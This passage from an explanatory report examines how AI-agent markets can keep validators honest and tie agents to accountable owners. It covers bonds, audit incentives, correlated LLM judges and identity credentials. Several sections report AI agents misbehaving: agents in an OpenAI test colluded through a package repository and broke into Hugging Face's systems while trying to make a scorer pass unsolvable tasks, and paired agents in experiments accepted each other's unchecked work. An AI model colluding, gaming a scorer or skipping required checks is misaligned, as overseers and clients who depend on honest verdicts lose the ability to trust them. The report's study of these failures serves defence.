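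| 5% | more than $10,000 |
| 50% | more than $1,000 |
| 90% | more than $556 |

Better detection reduces the required bond much faster than most validators could raise the money for it, and if the chance of detection is zero, no bond is large enough. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of rules for economies of agents, assumes that the chance of detecting work with the right format but the wrong meaning is about zero for a comparison of file fingerprints, 33 to 67 per cent when several agents repeat the work and a language model compares the results, and 70 to 90 per cent for human review. These figures concern an agent's work, but somebody who re-examines a validator's verdict has to use the same kinds of check.

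A bond that would deter one false verdict may not deter thirty. Suppose a validator sells 30 false passes for $500 each, collecting $15,000 before anyone investigates, and each pass has an independent 5 per cent chance of being exposed. The chance that at least one is exposed is about 79 per cent, but the validator can lose its bond only once. A $10,000 bond therefore costs it about $7,900 on average, so the fraud is profitable. To deter all 30 sales, the bond would have to exceed about $19,100. Clients therefore need to know both the size of a bond and how many verdicts it covers.

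Large bonds also put honest validators at risk. If an honest validator is wrongly convicted once in a hundred verdicts and loses a $10,000 bond each time, it loses $100 per verdict on average, which may be more than its fee. The risk is small when a verdict can be checked by comparing two computers' outputs, but considerable when the question is whether a contract review was good enough. Careful validators might refuse that kind of work while reckless ones accept it.

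Published results on bonds can look stronger than they are. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) models auditors who vote on whether a skill for AI agents is safe, and finds that truthful voting is the only stable strategy. But it assumes that the penalty exceeds an auditor's ordinary reward and that the reward exceeds the bribe, so a dishonest auditor loses money even before the penalty. The result doesn't cover larger bribes, and a criminal group that expects to steal thousands of passwords could offer far more than the reward.

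### Validators of agents have almost no track record

ERC-8004's Validation Registry, the obvious place to look for dishonest validators of agents, has hardly come into use. In April 2026, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* listed it as running only on test networks while the working group finished the procedure for TEE reports. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment on the main networks of Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain or Base up to 13 May, so they left it out of their study. In July, 0G Labs (2026) named only the identity and reputation registries when it described the deployment of ERC-8004 on its own blockchain. The official deployment still lacked the Validation Registry in September.

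One of the projects testing the idea reports in the Ethereum Magicians thread on ERC-8004 that it submitted a live test request. The procedure gives others at least 24 hours to dispute a result before it becomes final. Such tests show that the software can record a verdict, but not how validators behave when someone offers them money.

Validation also happens outside the registry, sometimes badly. For example, a public directory listed the malicious coding skill as having passed three security audits. This case doesn't show whether the auditors lied, ran weak tests or examined an earlier version. Evidence about incentives has to come from people and companies that certify other people's work.

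### Delve and DigiNotar

In March 2026, an anonymous group accused Delve, an American start-up, of selling fake compliance. Delve's software helps companies obtain security certifications such as SOC 2, a report that a supplier shows customers as evidence that it keeps their data safe. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, certification normally takes six to twelve months, but Delve promised it in days.

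In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company Delve had falsely convinced hundreds of customers that they complied with standards. According to the summary of the accusations in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. If the accusations are true, Delve invented results and the audit firms sold their approval.

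Delve disputes the account, and its chief executive described the source as a hacker, not a whistleblower. The most striking evidence is a set of 494 leaked reports, 493 of them reportedly near-identical down to the same typing error. This is good evidence that somebody copied the text, but weaker evidence that nobody did the checks, since auditors commonly reuse standard wording. The accusers' other claims are hard to assess because they are anonymous. The start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, later cut ties with it, and a class action followed, but neither event establishes that the accusations are true.

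The case is unproven, but IANS points out that if certifications are flawed, the legal liability may fall on the companies that relied on them. A firm could be in the same position if its planning agent hires a reviewer based on a bad certificate. The firm could have a claim against the validator, but that claim may be worth little if the validator is a start-up or an anonymous wallet.

The DigiNotar case is better documented, and the failure was different because outsiders took control of the validator. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. *Black Tulip* (2012), the report by Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, traces the break-in to 17 June 2011. The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar had an automated test that compared issued certificates with its records, but the test had stopped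 working. Staff discovered the problem on 19 July, when they got the test running again.

DigiNotar cancelled the false certificates it knew about, hired a security firm and believed by the end of July that it had contained the intrusion. In *Operation Black Tulip*, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, criticises the company for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities. DigiNotar had not cancelled one certificate that was valid for any Google address, and attackers used it for weeks to pose as Google and intercept traffic from about 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran.

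The deception came to light on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google forum a warning that Chrome had displayed. Chrome made an additional check on certificates for Google's own sites, so it didn't rely on DigiNotar alone. Users had never chosen DigiNotar. Browser makers had put it on a list of trusted issuers, and browsers normally accepted a certificate from any issuer on the list. A hiring agent that accepts a certificate from any validator on a long list is likewise exposed to the least secure of them.

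Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out more, because the intruder had controlled all eight servers that managed certificates and had tampered with their logs. Some false certificates might also have been practically indistinguishable from real ones. The Dutch government and most browser makers therefore stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, including those of honest customers, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

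DigiNotar lost everything, more than any bond would have taken, but the threat of that loss couldn't deter an intruder with no stake in the company. If anything, heavy penalties give a validator a reason to keep quiet about a break-in. A registry could counter this by treating validators that promptly report a break-in much more leniently than those that conceal one, and by requiring validators to keep copies of their logs where an intruder on their servers can't alter them.

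### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to make validators honest comes from a two-year experiment on environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit from a certified firm, which the plant chose and paid.

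Under the rules, an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification, an audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Plants and auditors said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

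The researchers randomly assigned about half of the experiment's 473 plants to a new system, in which each plant had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

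Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just under it, where they were less likely to attract attention than a very clean result. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the biggest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

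Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so honest firms joining the new system can't explain the result. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain it either. Doing the work properly cost an auditor roughly 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while average pay rose by only 21,000, so an auditor could have earned more by taking the raise and continuing to invent numbers.

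Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeated readings would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. They also caution that the findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

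ERC-8004 resembles Gujarat's old system because the agent's side picks the validator. ERC-8183 lets the client pick, but the client has its own reasons to prefer a particular verdict. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant describes a scheme in which evaluators lock up a minimum stake, wait through a warm-up period and then get jobs through a stake-weighted lottery, so that a client can't pick its evaluator in advance. This would reproduce Gujarat's random assignment and add a financial penalty.

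It would not reproduce the unannounced second visits, which worked because another team could return to the same outlet pipe and measure the same pollutants with the same equipment. A second review of a contract produces another opinion, and two honest validators may miss the same problem. The Gujarat regulator also knew who its auditors were, but in a lottery among anonymous wallets, an operator with 40 per cent of the stake can expect to judge 40 per cent of its own agents' jobs.

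## When several validators count as independent

A market can ask several validators and follow the majority instead of relying on a single evaluator drawn by lottery. GenLayer, a blockchain protocol for settling disputes between agents, works this way. Its founder told DL News that each case goes to five randomly selected computers, each running a large language model. Anyone can appeal the result to a new, larger group.

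GenLayer bases this design on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, a majority is more reliable than one voter and becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each validator is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right about 94 per cent of the time and a majority of nine about 98 per cent.

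Nine certificates issued under nine names may still contain the same errors. One operator may own several of the validators, or validators with different owners may cover for one another. Even honest validators with different owners may run similar models and overlook the same liability clause. Checking who owns each validator would expose a common owner, but it wouldn't help if unrelated companies relied on the same model.

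### What a majority assumes

A panel of validators can become unreliable well before its corrupt members outnumber the honest ones. For example, a majority vote among nine validators is sure to be right only if at least five of them are both honest and correct. If four are corrupt, all five honest validators have to be correct. If each of the five is independently right 80 per cent of the time, that happens only 33 per cent of the time.

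Groups that reach agreement by exchanging messages need a wider margin. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026), a proposal for such groups, uses the standard condition n ≥ 3f + 1, where n is the number of members and f is the number that may lie or stay silent. Because f members may never answer, the group has to act on n − f answers. Up to f of those may be false, and the honest answers must still outnumber them, so n − 2f has to be greater than f. A group of nine can therefore tolerate two bad members, while a group of ten can tolerate three.

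Both conditions count members, but an operator that can register validators freely decides how many of those members it controls. Suppose a pool contains 600 honest validators and 400 that belong to one operator. The operator would have a 40 per cent chance of being picked as a single evaluator, but it wins a majority in about 32 per cent of random panels of five and 15 per cent of panels of 25. If it registers another 500 validators, it holds 60 per cent of the pool and wins a majority in 68 per cent of panels of five and 85 per cent of panels of 25. Appeals to larger panels therefore help whichever side already holds most of the pool. If validators can register as easily as reviewers do, one operator could realistically flood the pool. On BNB Smart Chain, Xiong and colleagues flagged 96.3 per cent of ratings as coming from suspected Sybil reviewers.

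Selecting validators in proportion to their stake removes the advantage of having many wallets. Nine hundred wallets have the same chance of selection as one wallet with the same total stake. *Albatross* (2019), a design for running a blockchain, selects validators this way, using a random function that they can't manipulate. Random selection also makes it harder to bribe a panel in advance, because nobody knows who will be on it. But this method doesn't stop a rich operator from buying a large share of the seats, or reveal which wallets belong to the same operator.

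*AgentCity* ties every agent to a human owner and assumes that most owners are reasonable. This is a firmer basis than counting wallets, but most validators could still be dishonest if one bad owner runs hundreds of them. A panel could limit each owner to one vote if it can identify the owners. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends both stakes and verified identities for validators, and warns that a captured group can approve harmful actions while appearing to follow correct procedure.

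### Validators that learn to cover for each other

Defences against dishonest agents often do not account for collusion. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) present an auditor that detected 98 per cent of attacks and traced them to the right agent, but they assume that malicious agents cannot collude.

An incident in July 2026 shows why that assumption matters. Agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI were meant to be isolated from one another, but they used a package repository as a message board and jointly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent investigation which found that the agents were trying to make the test's scoring program pass tasks that could not be solved. Validators on a panel could also find a communication channel that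 its designers had overlooked, although the agents in this incident were not validators.

Agents can also start covering for each other without any plan to cheat. Luo and colleagues build on an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which two agents check each other's work over ten rounds. An agent may accept the other's work only after reading its complete log. The logs run to thousands of characters, but the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so the rule always requires them to reject the work. After each round, they learn whether their verdicts matched the true quality of the work and earn 10 points for each match.

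If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, accepting it unread earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). In Luo and colleagues' tests, p was about 0.87, so accepting the work, which broke the rule, earned 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it earned 1.3. Across the ten models that Shi and colleagues tested, pairs began accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6 per cent of runs.

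"Collusion" is a strong word for ignoring a rule that nobody can satisfy, especially when most of the accepted work is good. But a market that rates validators only on whether their verdicts are correct gives them a similar incentive to skip checks. If nine in ten agents are competent, a validator that passes every agent without checking is right nine times in ten.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested how to stop agents from accepting each other's unverified work once they have begun, using 15 saved histories for each of three models. When Cahyono told the agents that the rewards had ended, pairs still accepted unverified work in 56, 97 and 100 per cent of rounds, depending on the model. Replacing one agent with a newcomer running a different company's model also failed while the rewards continued. Mutual acceptance returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90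 when both agents were new.

Letting the agents send complete logs worked much better, with deliberately faulty work accepted in only 2 of 135 cases. Luo and colleagues instead changed the training, rewarding a model based on whether its verdict rested on the required evidence. This cut mutual acceptance without the log from 65 to 1 per cent of rounds. A client can't retrain a stranger's validator, but a market could give validators access to the evidence they need and refuse to pay for verdicts that don't cite it.

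### How many opinions a panel is worth

Now suppose that every validator is honest and has a different owner. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two validators. It is 0 if one validator's mistakes are unrelated to the other's, and 1 if they always make mistakes together. If the variance of one validator's errors, a measure of how much they fluctuate from case to case, is v, the variance of the average error of n validators is

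(v/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

The division by n is the usual benefit of averaging, and the part in brackets shows how much of it correlation takes away. The average of m independent validators would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

At r = 0.5, nine validators are equivalent to 9/5 = 1.8 independent ones. As the number of validators n grows, the equivalent number m approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 it never exceeds two.

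In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven families. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the most common answer among 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. At that level, the nine models count as only 2.18 independent votes, and even a much larger panel of this kind would count as no more than about 2.6.

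The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped.

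Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, which could explain some of the shared errors. But even on pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. It was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 votes on two other sets of sentences and a task comparing chatbot answers. Nobody has shown that the same number applies to contract reviews, or to models newer than the 2024 and 2025 ones on this panel.

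Mixing model families helped little. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The most closely correlated pair came from different companies, Anthropic and Google. A panel with only the best model from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, less than the full panel.

One possible reason is that developers train their models in similar ways. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of ten model families in hiring, found that post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds, increased agreement between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models' mistakes were strongly correlated, and warned that models acting as judges may overrate other models.

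GenLayer argues that a malicious input is much less likely to fool several different models than one. That is plausible for an attack that exploits a quirk of a single model, but Kohli's results suggest that a mixed panel gives much less protection against cases that are hard for many models. A single operator may also run the whole panel, since running five different models is as easy as running five copies of one.

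Validators can also make the same mistake because they read the same evidence. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a small language model estimate fictional companies' revenue from short memos that could be inaccurate. Bara combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95 per cent of the time. With one reading of a memo, it did so 94.0 per cent of the time. With 32 readings of the same memo, this fell to 26.3 per cent, because the range became much narrower while the memo's error remained. When the model instead read 16 different memos once each, the range contained the true revenue 92.7 per cent of the time.

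If an operator gives nine validators the same ten carefully selected contract reviews, the validators' agreement is evidence about those ten reviews but only weak evidence about the rest of the operator's work. Validators would do better to choose their own samples.

A client also cannot reliably tell from the verdicts alone whether validators worked independently. Suppose a reviewer is equally likely to be good or bad, and two validators, each right 70 per cent of the time, both pass it. The chance that the reviewer is good is 70 per cent if the second validator copied the first, but 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84 per cent, if they worked independently. The client sees the same two verdicts either way. GenLayer makes copying harder by having validators submit encrypted votes before anyone reveals theirs, but validators with the same owner can still share their answers privately.

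### The floor that shared mistakes set

The effective number of opinions is calculated from pairs of validators, so it doesn't show how often an entire panel misses the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, address this with a model from reliability engineering. Let γ be the chance that a shared weakness makes every validator miss a fault, and q the chance that a validator misses it for its own reasons when the shared weakness plays no part. The chance that all k validators miss the fault is

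γ + (1 − γ)q^k.

Suppose γ is 20 per cent and q is 10 per cent. One validator misses 28 per cent of faults, two both miss 20.8 per cent, and three all miss 20.08 per cent. More copies bring the figure closer to 20 per cent but never below it. Adding one validator that doesn't share the weakness can cut it to about 5.6 per cent (0.20 × 0.28), even if that validator also misses 28 per cent of faults on its own.

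This calculation assumes that one objection is enough to stop a bad reviewer. A majority vote would miss more faults but reject fewer good reviewers. Under the one-objection rule, nine independent validators that each wrongly fail 5 per cent of good reviewers would together reject 37 per cent of them. The rule would also let a single dishonest validator block a competitor.

The 20 per cent is an illustration, and the real floor for validators of agents is unknown. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat Kohli's panel as worth about two votes, assume that each validator misses 10 per cent of faults, and calculate a floor of 4.6 per cent. They stress that this is the highest floor consistent with those figures. If some faults are harder to spot than others, the same correlation between pairs can arise with no floor at all. With nine validators, 0.94 per cent of faults would then escape all of them, instead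 of 4.64 per cent. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to test at least three validators on the same known faults.

### Grading a validator's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose replacing the label "independent" with three grades, each from 0 to 3, for who controls the validator, which technical components it shares with the agent under review, and who could have altered its evidence without detection.

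| Grade | Control | Shared components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model and version, tools, safeguards and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the operator or provider could alter |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the operator pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records with an outside witness, which reveal later changes |
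| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the validator, which has enforceable access | No shared learned component, and an independent source of data | Records from protected hardware, which also guard against invention at the source |

A validator that an ERC-8004 operator chooses and pays can get at most a 2 for control. If the operator or validator doesn't disclose its components, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1, because both may use the same model. A client that hires nine validators also has to compare them with one another, since each validator is graded only against the agent it checks.

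The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. A validator under the operator's control can approve anything, one that shares the agent's model may miss the same faults, and altered records can support a false account. An attacker needs only one of these weaknesses, so high grades elsewhere don't make up for it. A regulator's auditor that runs the agent's model on the agent's account of events therefore gets a 0.

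The objection to this rule is that a 2 on one scale may not offer the same protection as a 2 on another. In the paper's calculations, an internal team with entirely different technology and protected records is graded 1, 3 and 3, and it catches and reports 51.6 per cent of the faults it is worst at finding. A validator graded 2 on every scale has a higher overall grade but catches and reports only 45.8 per cent. Splitting one level of a scale into two would also change some overall grades, even though the validators had not changed.

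Ghanem and Al-Bander concede this and want validators to publish all three grades. They still prefer the lowest grade to an average, because the average overstated the worst-case protection in 92.2 per cent of the 64 possible combinations and the lowest grade did so in 26.6 per cent. The lowest grade is therefore useful as a warning, but a client choosing between two validators should look at all three grades.

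These percentages follow from the model's assumptions. For example, the paper calculates that an internal team using a second agent from the same model family would catch and report only 5.9 per cent of the faults that its logs could reveal. This assumes that shared causes account for 90 per cent of a same-family validator's misses and that the team reports 60 per cent of what it finds. With an assumed overall miss rate of 10 per cent, the second agent catches 9.9 per cent of the faults that the first one missed, and 60 per cent of that is 5.9 per cent. Other plausible values give results from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. The model also assumes that the validator and the operator don't collude in ways the grades fail to capture, so even three grades of 3 would not rule out a secret agreement between them.

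## Proving who is behind an agent

A client can't judge a validator's independence without knowing who controls it. The same information would have exposed the contract reviewer, whose 212 clients were wallets belonging to its own operator. If each wallet had carried a credential traceable to that operator, the planning agent would have counted all their opinions as one.

A signature is enough to stop others from impersonating the key holder. It doesn't stop one operator from posing as many (a Sybil attack), because anyone can generate as many keys as they like. Limiting these identities requires tying each key to something the operator can't easily get more of, such as a registered company or a human being. These checks don't test honesty, so a fraudster who signs under its own name will still pass them all.

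### Keys published at a web address

The scanners that GreyNoise caught using 13 crawler names only had to copy a line of text. Web Bot Auth, a protocol for signing web requests, lets websites check a signature, which is harder to copy. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft.

The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a secure web address, usually a fixed location on its own domain. For each request, the agent's software signs the name of the website it is visiting, the address of the published key, and the times when the signature becomes valid and expires. The website fetches the key, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later visits. The domain's owner vouches for the key by publishing it. The certificates that secure ordinary web pages show that the key came from that domain, but no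 outside body vouches for the operator.

A stranger can therefore no longer pass as OpenAI's agent by typing its name. But Meunier and Major stress that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol also doesn't prevent an agent from "abandoning a URL and standing up another one", because they designed it for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. An operator can create new addresses for free under a domain it already owns, although a careful website would group those together.

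A signature that covers only the website's name works for any page on that site until it expires, so someone who captures one request can reuse its signature. The draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check whether someone has used a signature before. An agent that places orders should also sign the exact page and a hash of the order.

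The protocol has no way to revoke a key. An operator whose key is stolen can remove it from the published address, but websites will keep accepting it until they refresh their copies, which can take a day in the draft's example. Short expiry times on signatures don't help, because a thief with the private key can sign new requests.

Agent name services also tie an agent's name and key to a domain. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents also use such a service to find each other by capability. The registry can cancel an entry or let it lapse. The domain check keeps strangers from using a bank's domain, but an agent on a domain that differs by one letter would still pass, because it does belong to that domain.

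### Identifiers that anyone can create

A decentralised identifier (DID) points to a public document, often on a blockchain, that lists the operator's current public key. The operator generates the key pair and creates the identifier, which doesn't depend on a domain or a company. The agent can keep the identifier when it moves to another platform, and the operator can replace a lost or stolen key by updating the document.

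A DID alone lets an agent prove only that it controls a key. A verifiable credential adds a signed statement from a third party, such as a bar association's confirmation that the holder of this DID is a licensed law firm. Since anyone could copy the credential, the checker sends a fresh random number, and the agent signs it together with the credential. The checker then knows that the bar association made the statement and that the agent controls the key for the DID named in it. This exposes a false claim to a licence, as long as the bar association checked the firm properly.

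Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, assume that attackers can register valid decentralized identifiers (DIDs) and copy models at negligible cost. Their framework therefore ties each agent to a responsible human through a time-limited permission. But that human can log in with an ordinary web account or another simple DID, and a determined person can collect enough of either to pose as 212 different people responsible for 212 agents.

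In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a system for issuing such identities on an Ethereum test network. Delays stayed within seconds and blockchain fees below one dollar. Low fees help small honest operators, but they would also let a fraudster get 212 identities for under $212. The threat model also assumes that issuers do their job correctly, so the results don't cover corrupt issuers.

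Revoking these credentials is difficult. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that an issuer can't reliably reach everyone who might check a credential unless a central provider stays in contact with them all. Current systems issue credentials that expire quickly and need frequent renewal, which is awkward for an agent that runs for months.

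### Companies and people as scarce identities

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote their framework for the Australian government, which published it in August 2026. To counter Sybil attacks, they recommend binding each agent to a principal, the party it acts for, in a way that other agents can check. A reputation system could then ignore praise between agents with the same principal. This works only if a principal can't easily pose as several.

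A legal-entity credential links an agent to a registered company. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of company codes and authorises issuers to give a company a signed version of its code, which it can use to identify itself online. The issuer checks the company against official records and can cancel the credential later. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF among the organisations building trust layers for AI agents. A client that receives such a credential learns which company is responsible for the agent and whom to sue if there is a dispute.

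The code identifies the company, though, not the people who own it. If a shell company and its credential cost $300 together, an operator could set up nine apparently independent validators for $2,700. To catch this, the client would have to trace each company to its ultimate owners, but some countries don't disclose them and a hired director can obscure who they are.

Proof of personhood ties an agent to a human being. Reid and colleagues define it as issuing each person at most one root credential. The issuer must ensure that nobody enrols twice, for example by checking passports or scanning irises. Websites already use phone numbers and payment cards for a similar purpose, but Reid and colleagues note that these depend on earlier identity checks and are hard to scale.

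Like the irreplaceable names that Friedman and Resnick proposed, the credential doesn't have to reveal who the person is. In one design, the person's device generates a secret number s, and the issuer signs it in a concealed form without seeing it. When the person registers an agent with a service d, the device calculates a pseudonym

N = H(s, d),

where H is a hash function. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof that N comes from a secret the issuer has signed. If the person registers another agent with the same service, N is the same, so the service knows that one person is behind both. A different service receives a different N and can't match the two.

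Under this scheme, Moltbook's 1.5 million agent accounts could all still post, but readers could see that they belonged to about 17,000 people. The scheme works less well for panels of validators, because a company with nine employees can supply nine real people who all follow the same instructions. A client choosing a panel needs to know who employs the people behind it.

| Mechanism | What a checker learns | How it ends | What a second identity takes |
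|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The holder of a key published at this web address signed the request | The operator removes the key and websites refresh their copies | Another web address |
| Agent name service | The agent's name belongs to this domain and the registration is current | The registry cancels the entry or lets it lapse | Another domain |
| Decentralised identifier | The agent controls the key listed for this identifier | The operator replaces the key or abandons the identifier | Another key pair |
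| Verifiable credential | A particular issuer made this statement about the key's holder | It expires or the issuer cancels it | Whatever the issuer demands |
| Legal-entity credential | This company answers for the agent | The issuer cancels it | Another company |
| Personhood credential | One person stands behind all agents with this pseudonym | It expires or the service blocks the pseudonym | Another person's credential |

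None of these mechanisms tests an agent's skill, and which software is running needs a separate proof.

### One request from the firm to the reviewer

Suppose the firm wants its planning agent to buy a contract review, and the review service requires proof of who is paying. The proof has four steps.

1. An issuer checks the firm's registration and signs a credential that links the firm to its public key.
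2. The firm signs a permission for the agent's key. The agent may spend up to $500 on contract reviews until Friday evening.
3. The agent signs a request to review the contract with a particular hash for $400. It includes the service's name and a random number the service has just sent, so nobody can reuse the request.
4. The service checks all three signatures, confirms that the credential and the permission are still valid, and compares the request with the limits.

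*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends that a service also set its own limits, such as a spending cap, and send the customer a receipt. These measures matter because a hijacked agent still has a valid chain of signatures.

The planning agent should demand an equivalent chain from the reviewer before sending a confidential contract. It could then use the chain to identify the company responsible for the review.

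Delegation becomes harder when an agent passes on part of its permission. If the planning agent hires two sub-agents, it can sign a narrower permission for each, and a service can check that neither exceeds the one above it. But if each sub-agent receives a limit of $300, both chains are valid and together they allow $600. A service that receives only one chain can't keep a running total, so somebody else has to.

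Huang and colleagues give the example of a financial planning agent that creates separate agents for market analysis and tax. If the tax agent reads a client's data without authorisation, it is unclear whether the planning agent or the user is responsible. Most online services handle permissions with OAuth, the standard that lets a person give an app access to a calendar without sharing a password. Huang and colleagues argue that OAuth works better when permission is passed on once than when it is passed along a chain of agents.

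A permission can also change while the agent is working. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company mistakenly lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its limit only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, and closes a deal above the new limit. It should have checked again before committing. Huang and colleagues point out that cancelling a permission at its source isn't enough if three services have each stored a copy, because all three have to drop it.

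In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a chain of this kind between organisations. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, which issues credentials to its agents, and partners exchange their authorities' public keys in advance. The receiving side checks that the certificate matches the agent's key, that a partner's authority signed it, and that the authority is certifying only its own organisation's agents.

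Nguyen and Husain ran 14 kinds of attack on agents using five older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o-mini. The models' own refusals alone stopped 43 per cent of attacks. Checking keys and certificates raised this to 61 per cent, and further checks on the agents' software and actions raised it to 84 per cent. They inferred some of the results in these overall figures instead of measuring them. Prompt injection, which works through agents with genuine identities, succeeded about as often with the checks as without them.

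Checking the key and certificate took about 0.15 milliseconds, and normal tasks succeeded about as often with all the protections on as without them. The simulation ran on a single computer, so this time excludes network delays, but it suggests that checking signatures will not slow agents down much. Vetting operators before issuing credentials is likely to be much slower and more expensive, and the experiment didn't cover it.

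### Valid credentials in the wrong hands

One of Nguyen and Husain's attacks is called "stolen certificate", but it used a certificate from an authority that the partners didn't recognise, and their checks stopped it every time. A thief with a genuine certificate and its private key would pass the same checks, because the thief's signatures would be identical to the owner's.

The owner's best protection is to keep the key in hardware that signs requests but never releases it. Access tokens are easier to steal because many work for whoever holds them. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Bormann, 2026) describes a way to bind each token to a key held by the client. If Moltbook had used such tokens, the 1.5 million that leaked would have been useless without the matching keys. Once a theft is discovered, the damage depends on how quickly others stop accepting the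 key. In Nguyen and Husain's test, cutting off a compromised partner stopped 93 per cent of attacks through it, and four of the five failures were trials that the judging models had not scored.

An operator can rent other people's identities instead of stealing them. The contract reviewer's operator paid transaction fees for its 212 ratings, about 57 cents in total at the median fee on Base. If the registry counted only one rating per person and people rented out their credentials for $20 each, the same ratings would cost $4,240. An operator that gained $37 per job by passing as a good reviewer would recover that after 115 jobs. Personhood credentials can therefore make fake ratings thousands of times more expensive without making them unprofitable.

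The rent could also be much lower than $20, because someone who never intends to use an agent registry loses nothing by lending out a pseudonym that works only there. Making people liable for whatever agents do under their credentials would raise the rent, but a court would then need a way to identify them.

A corrupt issuer can create identities without any of these costs. The number of parties it can harm depends on whom it may vouch for. The intruder at DigiNotar could issue a certificate for Google because browsers let any recognised issuer vouch for any website. Nguyen and Husain's rule that an authority may vouch only for its own organisation blocked this kind of attack in every trial. But the rule doesn't stop an organisation from inventing a thousand agents of its own, so clients should count all of an organisation's agents as one party.

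An issuer of personhood credentials vouches for strangers, so it could invent people and sell their credentials. The privacy protections would make the fakes indistinguishable from real ones. Publishing the number of credentials issued in each country would expose only an issuer that had created a great many fakes. Regular audits of the enrolment process would help more, but the auditors would need the same scrutiny as any other validator.

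### What is in use in late 2026

Several large companies already sign their agents' web requests. Rijo's explainer lists OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Amazon's platform for running agents and part of the traffic from Google's agent. Google calls its version experimental and advises websites to keep checking network addresses as their main test. Amazon signs with one key for the whole service, so for now the signature shows that a request came through Amazon but not which customer sent it.

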